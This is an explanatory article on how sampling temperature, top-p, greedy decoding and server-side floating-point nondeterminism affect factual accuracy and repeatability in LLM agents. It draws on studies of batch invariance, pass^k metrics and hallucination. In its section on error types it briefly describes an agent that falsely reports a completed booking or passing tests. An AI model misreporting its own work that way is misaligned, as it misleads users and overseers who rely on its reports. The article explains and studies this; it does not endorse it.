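# How decoding and sampling choices affect factual reliability in multi-step agents

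## How does an agent turn probabilities into actions?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A much simpler procedure, the decoding rule, then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A chatbot's reply often takes a few hundred of these rounds. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a command line, until a task ends. The decoding rule also picks the tokens that make up the queries and commands the tools carry out.

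Most decoding rules involve some chance, and developers can often adjust how much. The best-known setting is the sampling temperature. Lower values favor the most likely tokens, while higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. The usual advice is to set it low for factual work and higher for creative work, but Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that prompting guides rarely cite any evidence for the values they recommend. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that developers cannot adjust the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. In those cases, the provider's settings apply.

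### One token at a time

The last layer of the model produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and temperature enters at this point:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes them sum to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unaltered probabilities. At any other temperature, this is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling, so T = 0.5 squares them and T = 2 takes their square roots.

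Suppose a coding agent has written the command "cat config/settings." and needs a file extension to finish it. The only candidates are yaml, with probability 0.60, json with 0.25, toml with 0.10 and ini with 0.05. (A real model would also give a small probability to every other token in its vocabulary.) Squaring these probabilities gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.435. Dividing 0.36 by 0.435 gives yaml a new probability of 0.83. The other entries are calculated the same way.

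| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaml | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| json | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| toml | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| ini | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

Temperature changes the odds of yaml against ini but never their ranking. The odds are 144 to 1 at T = 0.5, 12 to 1 at T = 1, and about 3.5 to 1 at T = 2.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here yaml, instead of sampling. As T approaches zero, the softmax puts nearly all the probability on that token. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so in practice "temperature 0" means greedy decoding. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output, though small numerical differences on real servers can still change it.

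Greedy decoding can, however, miss the most probable text as a whole. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.4, while another opening token has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening because it is the more probable token, but the resulting text has probability 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the second.

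Other rules still sample at random but from a shorter list of candidates, because the thousands of unlikely tokens can together hold enough probability to spoil a text. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), for instance, describes a story generator that drew each word from the ten most likely. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, lets the number vary and was introduced by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then divides each of those probabilities by the set's total so that they sum to 1. With p = 0.9 in the example, yaml and json reach only 0.85, so top-p also keeps toml, which brings the total to 0.95, and drops ini. If yaml alone had held 0.95, top-p would have kept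 only yaml, whereas top-k with k = 3 would have kept three tokens in both cases.

Temperature and top-p interact. If the software applies temperature first, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 0.5 and all four at T = 2. Raising the temperature without changing top-p therefore also lets more tokens through the filter.

*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico guide for non-specialists, explains that temperature changes how a model samples without changing its knowledge. If the file on disk is settings.yaml, greedy decoding picks the right name every time and sampling at T = 1 picks it 60% of the time. If the file is settings.json, greedy decoding is wrong every time, sampling at T = 1 is right 25% of the time, and sampling at T = 2 is right slightly more often. Whether less randomness means fewer errors depends on how often the most likely token is correct, which no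 formula can determine.

### From tokens to actions

A program around the model, the scaffold (some developers call it a harness), carries out actions the model cannot perform itself, such as opening a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model then generates tokens that form either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends both the call and the tool's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin says this could take hundreds of calls.

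In one of Bolin's examples, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to the shell tool whose arguments are the command "cat README.md" and the name of a working directory. The model generates these arguments token by token, as it does any other text. The scaffold executes them as written, and the file's contents become part of the next prompt.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the full record of a run, its trajectory, as one long string:

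τ = C_1 ⊕ G_1 ⊕ R_1 ⊕ G_2 ⊕ R_2 ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C_1 is the initial prompt, each G is text from the model, each R is the reply from a tool or the environment, and ⊕ means joining end to end. The decoding rule acts directly only on the G's, but it also affects the R's, because each R is a reply to the G before it. Everything to the left then feeds into the next G. Changing one word in a search query can bring back different pages, and the agent then works from different evidence, even if every later token is the most likely one.

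If the agent samples toml to complete the half-written command and no such file exists, the tool returns an error. The error goes into the prompt, and the agent can use another step to try a different name. But suppose the directory holds both settings.yaml and an outdated settings.json. If the agent samples json, the tool returns a readable file with the wrong values, and nothing in the prompt marks them as wrong.

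An agent's notes also become part of its later input. If it writes down "the contract ends in March", that sentence will later appear in its prompt alongside text from actual documents. Summaries can replace the documents entirely. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so Codex replaces the history of a long conversation with something shorter. Bolin writes that in an early version, the model produced a summary and the scaffold used it as the new input. (The current version returns a list of items that includes an encrypted one.) After such a replacement, the agent can't correct details that the summary garbled unless it goes back to the source.

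### What counts as a factual error

Researchers have usually divided the false output of plain language models into statements that conflict with verifiable facts and statements that depart from what the user supplied. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, that agents need more categories because an agent's mistakes can arise at any stage of the loop and can take the form of actions. Four kinds of error matter most for questions about decoding.

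Fabrication is stating a specific fact that the available sources do not contain, such as a revenue figure that is in none of the pages the agent opened. Failed grounding is misstating or omitting a fact that the sources do contain. These errors need different tests. For research agents, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends groundedness checks, which verify that retrieved sources support the claims, and coverage checks, which list the key facts a good answer must include. Both are necessary, because a report that makes almost no claims will easily pass a groundedness check.

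An agent can make errors within a tool call by supplying the wrong arguments. Lin and colleagues list incorrect, omitted and invented values. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, shows how exact an agent must be. To return one water bottle, the agent must supply the order number #W2890441, a ten-digit item number and a payment method identifier, and the attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. Some errors are caught by the tool, which returns an error message if the payment identifier is missing from the customer's profile. But in the airline tasks, the agent itself enters how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool can accept a wrong number because it does not check it against the airline's baggage rules.

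The last kind is a false report of the agent's own work. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Anyone who reads only the final message can easily miss this. A false report midway through a task also does damage, because an agent that later finds "tests passed" in its history has little reason to run the tests.

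### Being right and being repeatable

An agent can give the same answer every time and still be unreliable. In the settings.json example, greedy decoding makes the agent ask for the wrong file on every run. Running it again to check would only repeat the mistake, which could look like confirmation.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while a success rate of 0.5 scores 0 and a rate of 0.8 scores only 0.36. They count consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that if an agent always fails on the same known set of tasks, its developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them, which is much harder when the failures vary between runs. This is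 a fair reason to value consistency in deployment, but reliability in this wider sense can increase without any increase in the number of true statements. Finding that a setting makes an agent more consistent therefore doesn't show that it makes the agent more factually accurate.

Three measures keep track of both. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work like customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. From n runs of a task with c successes, the estimates are:

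pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. A benchmark score averages the results over all tasks. If eight of ten runs on a task succeed, pass@1 is 80%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 28 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

Plugging the observed 80% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead of counting combinations consistently underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The matching shortcut for pass^k, p^k, tends to overestimate it. The combinatorial formulas are right on average but very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, applies them to the same ten runs at k = 8 and gets a pass^8 of 2.2% and a pass@8 of 100%. It interprets the 2.2% as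 the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is higher, at about 17% (0.8 to the eighth power). The pass^8 formula would have returned 0 for seven successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. Its results average out to 17% over many batches of ten, but a single batch gives a very imprecise estimate at k = 8.

Because pass@k and pass^k are averaged over tasks, they can separate repeatable errors from scattered ones. For example, two agents could each have a pass@1 of 60%. If one always solves the same six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its pass@8 is above 99.9% and its pass^8 is below 2%. Which agent is preferable depends on whether correct attempts can be identified. A coding agent may have unit tests that can pick out one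 correct solution among eight, in which case scattered failures do little harm beyond using more computing time. Factual answers often have no such test, so a high pass@k means only that the attempts probably include a correct answer.

Calibration is how well an agent's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A well-calibrated agent gets about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. The agent can state its confidence directly, or someone can compute it from probabilities.

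## Where does the randomness come from, and why is temperature 0 not deterministic?

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ for four reasons. The sampler may draw different tokens. The server may compute slightly different logits from the same text. A tool may return a different result, perhaps because a web page has changed. And the provider may have replaced the model or the software that runs it. Temperature controls only the sampler's draw, which is also the only source of variation that developers introduce on purpose.

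To make the draw, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. Each token has a share of that interval equal to its probability, and the software picks the token whose share contains the number. In the settings-file example, yaml had probability 0.60 and json 0.25, so a number below 0.60 gives yaml and a number between 0.60 and 0.85 gives json. The numbers are pseudo-random, meaning a formula produces them from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Greedy decoding doesn't use these numbers because it skips the draw.

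Tools and test machines can matter as much as the model. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, on six configurations that differed only in the computing resources they allowed. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), scores differed by 6 percentage points between the configurations with the most and least resources. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they otherwise failed.

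A model can change while its name stays the same. In the best-known case, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023 (recounted in *PromptResponse*, 2026). No sampling setting protects a developer against such a change.

### From a busy server to a different word

The numerical differences are harder to see, and they make temperature 0 nondeterministic in practice. The fullest explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

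Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, because the exact sum is closer to 1 than to 1.0078, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. In a separate test, Horace He shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero 10,000 times, adding them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

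Each token requires a vast number of such sums, and server load affects the order of the additions. A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it handles many users' requests together, so the server groups them into batches, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. When a batch is large, there is enough work for every GPU core to compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial totals at the end, which changes the rounding. One user's logits therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server, although no information passes between their requests.

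Small differences in the computed probabilities usually don't change the output, because the most likely token is far enough ahead. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question that produced identical text up to a certain point. At the next token, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. That word then became part of the input for every later token.

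In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They sent 350 requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second, and compared the outputs, each 512 tokens long. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. After the first difference, the next one usually followed almost at once. Flips are therefore rare per token, but a long output has many chances for one, and a single flip can change the rest of the output.

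The test in He's post shows the combined effect. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but the mechanism that caused the split doesn't favor true continuations over false ones, or the reverse.

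### Why parallel threads are not the usual cause

Before this post, people commonly blamed the GPU's parallelism. The explanation was that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the changing order to thread scheduling.

In some GPU operations, the order of addition does depend on which core finishes first, because an "atomic add" lets each core add its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But He points out that the forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. The standard software combines partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. To demonstrate, he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

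A server that received exactly the same batch of requests twice would therefore return the same outputs. Users see variation because the other requests in the batch keep changing. He adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem, which would be unexpected if parallel threads were the cause.

Gond and colleagues agree that the forward pass does not use atomic additions, but there is at least one exception. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source model server vLLM, mentions an operation for LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customize a model) that uses atomic additions unless the user turns on a special mode. On a server running such adapters, racing threads may well contribute to the randomness.

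### Identical output has a cost

Horace He's remedy is batch invariance, which means that every sum in the forward pass is computed in the same order whatever the batch size. This required new code for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization. With it, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical.

Batch invariance also made the server slower, because servers normally split up sums for small batches to save time. Generating 1,000 short outputs with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. The developers of SGLang, another open-source server, soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for He's version. In one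 of its tests, 50 trials with batches of varying composition gave as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode.

The averages don't show that one request for deterministic output can slow down every request in a batch on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and the rate fell to 415. They propose generating tokens with the faster code and then recomputing them in windows of a fixed size, which gives every token a reproducible order of addition. If the two versions differ, the server goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests in their tests never needed this correction.

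As of late 2026, vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta and off by default, although it has now been tested on large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. People who use a model through a provider's API depend on the provider to turn on any such mode.

### How much the answers change

Batch invariance prevents changes in load from affecting results on one kind of machine. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They repeated the test in three number formats. BF16 keeps 7 bits of fraction, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, across the 12 setups.

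| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The 9.15 looks large because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it amounts to about three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Even so, individual outputs were very unstable in BF16, where over 90% of those 500 problems produced diverging texts, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models were less stable because their outputs are much longer and their top two tokens often have similar probabilities.

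FP32 still rounds, and the order of addition still matters, but the errors are so small that they seldom change which token is chosen. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

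Changing only the number format can change the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small models on identical hardware in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs within each format were bit-identical, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and task. The outputs diverged at near-ties, as expected from He's explanation. In one set of 59 diverging outputs, 30 split at a token where the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16. Lowering the temperature can't break such a tie, because it divides both logits by the same number.

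How often different text changes the result depends on the task. Switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B got the right answer on 19% of grade-school mathematics problems. On short programming problems, the same model wrote identical text only 26% of the time, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail outcome 98% of the time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes technical non-determinism in a model call from non-deterministic behavior in the surrounding process, and argues that the process can be controlled without making every call repeatable. For an agent, a reworded comment may have no effect, while a different file name in a command can change the rest of the run. Agents make many calls per task, and their benchmark scores vary even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between coding runs.

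Researchers documented nondeterminism at temperature 0 before anyone had explained it well. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran each task ten times with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between runs. Individual answers varied more than overall accuracy did. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of the questions correctly at least once in ten runs, but only 3% correctly every time.

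Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs were less stable, and they suspected that batching and similar optimizations on the providers' servers caused the instability. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs without those optimizations, its outputs were repeatable. This was good evidence for the explanation Horace He gave a year later.

### Estimating a temperature from outside

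Developers sometimes don't know what temperature their model runs at. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as hiring screeners, loan officers and triage nurses treat people differently when only the name changes. Three of their four models were hosted Anthropic models, and the software they used to reach them exposed neither a temperature nor a seed. They therefore sent identical requests more than once to measure how much the scores varied when the name stayed the same.

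The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on a local machine at temperature 0 and gave the same score on 97.3% of repeated requests. In one check, three identical requests to it at temperature 0 returned two different decisions. The hosted models repeated their scores far less often, at 55.6% for Fable, 45.1% for Sonnet and 34.8% for Haiku.

To convert these rates into temperatures, they ran the local model on the hiring task at six known temperatures and recorded how often it repeated its score.

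| Temperature of the local model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score on a repeated request | 98% | 74% | 64% | 41% | 38% | 27% |

Haiku's 34.8% falls between the last two columns, which suggests a temperature of about 0.85. The same method gives about 0.56 for Sonnet and 0.47 for Fable.

These numbers are rough guesses. The method assumes that all the models spread their probability over the possible scores in a similar way, which Morla and colleagues acknowledge they cannot check. A model that splits its probability evenly between 78 and 82 will give the same score twice only half the time at any temperature above 0. If a hosted model writes hidden reasoning before its score, a difference anywhere in that reasoning can also change the score, which would make the temperature look higher than it is. Their first conclusion, that the hosted models were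 not decoding greedily or close to it, is safer because the gap from 97.3% is large and the estimated temperatures are all well above 0.

Even when an API accepts a temperature setting, the setting may have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, set the temperature to 0 on every call. The routing service OpenRouter accepted this for OpenAI's reasoning models without returning an error, but the models still sampled at their default temperature. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts the setting and ignores it.

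### Five common misconceptions

With the same input and the same arithmetic, a neural network always produces the same logits, and only the decoding rule adds chance. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), which asked models to simulate coin flips, shows why this distinction matters. The coin can be biased even when the sampler's draw is perfectly random, because the logits determine the odds of heads and tails. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.8, an ideal sampler will produce heads 80% of the time.

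The University of New Mexico guide also points out that temperature does not change what a model has learned. The same coin-flip study found that above a temperature of 1.5, outputs contained so much random text that finding a coin flip in them was impractical. This happened because the sampler was picking unlikely tokens so often that the text became incoherent.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same output, because a seed fixes only the random numbers. Suppose the sampler draws 0.6005. If rounding puts yaml's probability at 0.600 in one run and 0.601 in another, the same draw gives json in the first run and yaml in the second. How far rounding moves a probability depends on the probability itself. At T = 1, a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about

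p(1 − p)δ

This is 0.25δ when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this pattern across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

The random numbers used in sampling can also make output hard to repeat. LMSYS explains that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library that most model servers use, is not deterministic under batching. SGLang's replacement uses the seed to compute a separate random number for each token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. Greedy decoding alone doesn't guarantee repeatable output, but this method combined with batch-invariant code makes output repeatable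 even at temperatures above 0.

Temperature 0 also does not eliminate hallucination, because the most likely token can be false, as in the settings.json example. If an agent must fill in a revenue figure that none of its sources contain, greedy decoding will still produce the most likely figure, unless the model assigns a higher probability to saying that it doesn't know. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes output at temperature 0 as "highly predictable though not necessarily accurate".

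Finally, identical outputs can still be wrong. The most repeatable model that Atil and colleagues tested on college mathematics was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave the same answer in all ten runs on 89 of the 100 questions. That answer was correct on 34 of those questions and wrong on the other 55.

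## Does a lower temperature make single answers more accurate?

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps when that answer is true and hurts when it is false. Suppose a model is asked two questions, each with two possible answers, and assigns the true answer a probability of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The table shows its chance of answering correctly.

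| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (truth at 0.7) | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Question 2 (truth at 0.3) | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy stays at 50%, but sampling at T = 1 gets each question wrong some of the time, while greedy decoding always gets the first right and the second wrong.

On a longer exam, the average score depends on the mix of questions. If 80 of 100 questions are like the first one, greedy decoding scores 80% and sampling at T = 1 scores 62%. If only 20 are, greedy decoding scores 20% and sampling scores 38%.

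The usual advice to set the temperature low makes most sense for a well-calibrated model. On questions where such a model splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two answers, always choosing the likelier one scores 70%, while sampling scores 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The advantage shrinks when the model is nearly certain, and at a probability of 0.99 the scores are 99% and 98%. The argument also assumes that greedy decoding finds the most likely answer, but picking the likeliest token at each step can miss it.

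### A likely first token can lead to an unlikely answer

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday in day-month form. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and spreads the other 95% evenly over the 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.26%, so "I don't know" is about 19 times as likely as any single date.

If a model writes dates one digit at a time, starting with a two-digit day, and spreads 95% of its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates, the digit 1 has a probability of 31%, because 120 of those dates fall between the 10th and the 19th of a month. The first token of "I don't know" has the remaining 5%, so greedy decoding starts with 1 and completes a made-up date.

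When a model reasons before it answers, many different lines of reasoning can end in the same answer, and that answer's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Greedy decoding follows only one line, which may not lead to the most probable answer. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) cite Wang and Zhou's observation that models can reason by considering alternative decoding paths.

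### Some errors begin in training

A decoding rule can only choose among the answers to which the model assigns a reasonable probability, and training may not have made the correct answer one of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. A lower temperature could have made the three answers agree without making them correct.

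Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can perform this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

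Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that cannot tell which birthdays are true will therefore also write false ones.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The estimate comes from a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things seen only once to gauge how much remains unseen.

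The error rate in this theorem is for sampling at T = 1. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities and usually worsens calibration, so in principle it can reduce errors below the bound for a calibrated model. But if the model has no information about a person's birthday, its most likely date is no better than any other guess.

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could avoid them by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database and answering "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 90%, an error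 loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This scoring could change which answer is most likely, whereas temperature only changes how often the model gives it.

### Early tests found little effect below 1

Renze and Guven tested the usual advice using multiple-choice questions from ten problem sets, covering subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics. They ran nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on a 100-question exam at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, collecting ten answers to each question at each temperature. They also ran GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam. They tried five prompting techniques on GPT-3.5, ranging from a request for only the answer to a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with self-criticism.

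Accuracy did not change significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1.0 for any model or prompting technique. On the 1,000-question exam the p-value was 0.403, meaning that if temperature had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. Above a temperature of 1.0, GPT-3.5's text became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at around 1.6.

Two of the ten problem sets did show significant differences, but the cause was the pattern in the two-question example. At temperature 0, the model got each question either always right or always wrong. Its results on each question were more mixed at higher temperatures, but the average over all questions stayed about the same. Accuracy on most questions was also already near 0% or 100%, so temperature could change little.

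This doesn't prove that temperature has no effect. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions. Because some questions are much harder than others, the test can miss a small, steady decline across the same questions. Most of the models did show a gradual decline, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

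Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination directly in *HalluDial*. They gave models background knowledge and a conversation to continue, then counted replies that contradicted the knowledge or went beyond it. At a temperature of 1.0, between 2.8% and 13.4% of replies did so, depending on the model. As they raised the temperature, the rate stayed low and stable at first, then increased sharply.

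The exact rates are doubtful because another model judged which replies contained hallucinations. Luo and colleagues trained this judge from Llama-2-7B, and on naturally occurring hallucinations it matched GPT-4's labels 79% of the time. About 76% of the replies in their data had no hallucination, so labeling every reply as hallucination-free would have been almost as accurate. Judging error is less likely to explain a sudden rise in the rate, but such a rise could reflect incoherent text as well as false facts.

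### Above 1, many models stop giving answers

Incoherence explains most of the accuracy lost at higher temperatures in a more recent test. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

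For the six models that lost the most accuracy, the share of responses that reached the length limit or gave no recognizable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of finished responses with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. La Rosa had another model inspect a sample of the responses that reached the limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, every such response at a temperature of 1.3 was incoherent, while every one at 0.7 was sensible but unfinished.

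How much accuracy a model loses at high temperatures depends partly on its later training. Hermes-3-8B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost 19 points instead of 38. Llama-3.1-8B was also the only one of the 13 models whose accuracy had clearly dropped at a temperature of 1.0, by about 8 points. The exact figures are uncertain because each exam had only 50 questions, and all 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business. But La Rosa also gave three of the models a second set of 50 MMLU-Pro questions from all subject areas, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy again dropped much more than that of the other two.

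Default temperatures are usually between 0.6 and 1.0, so few deployed systems run at 1.3. The more practical question is whether lowering the temperature from 1.0 or 0.7 to 0 reduces factual errors.

### A large test of answers from documents

Roig (2026) studied this at a much larger scale for the company Kamiwaza AI in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* The study covered 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs per setting. It used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input, because the models had to read long collections of documents. All 35 models read collections of 32,000 tokens, 26 also read 128,000, and 11 read 200,000.

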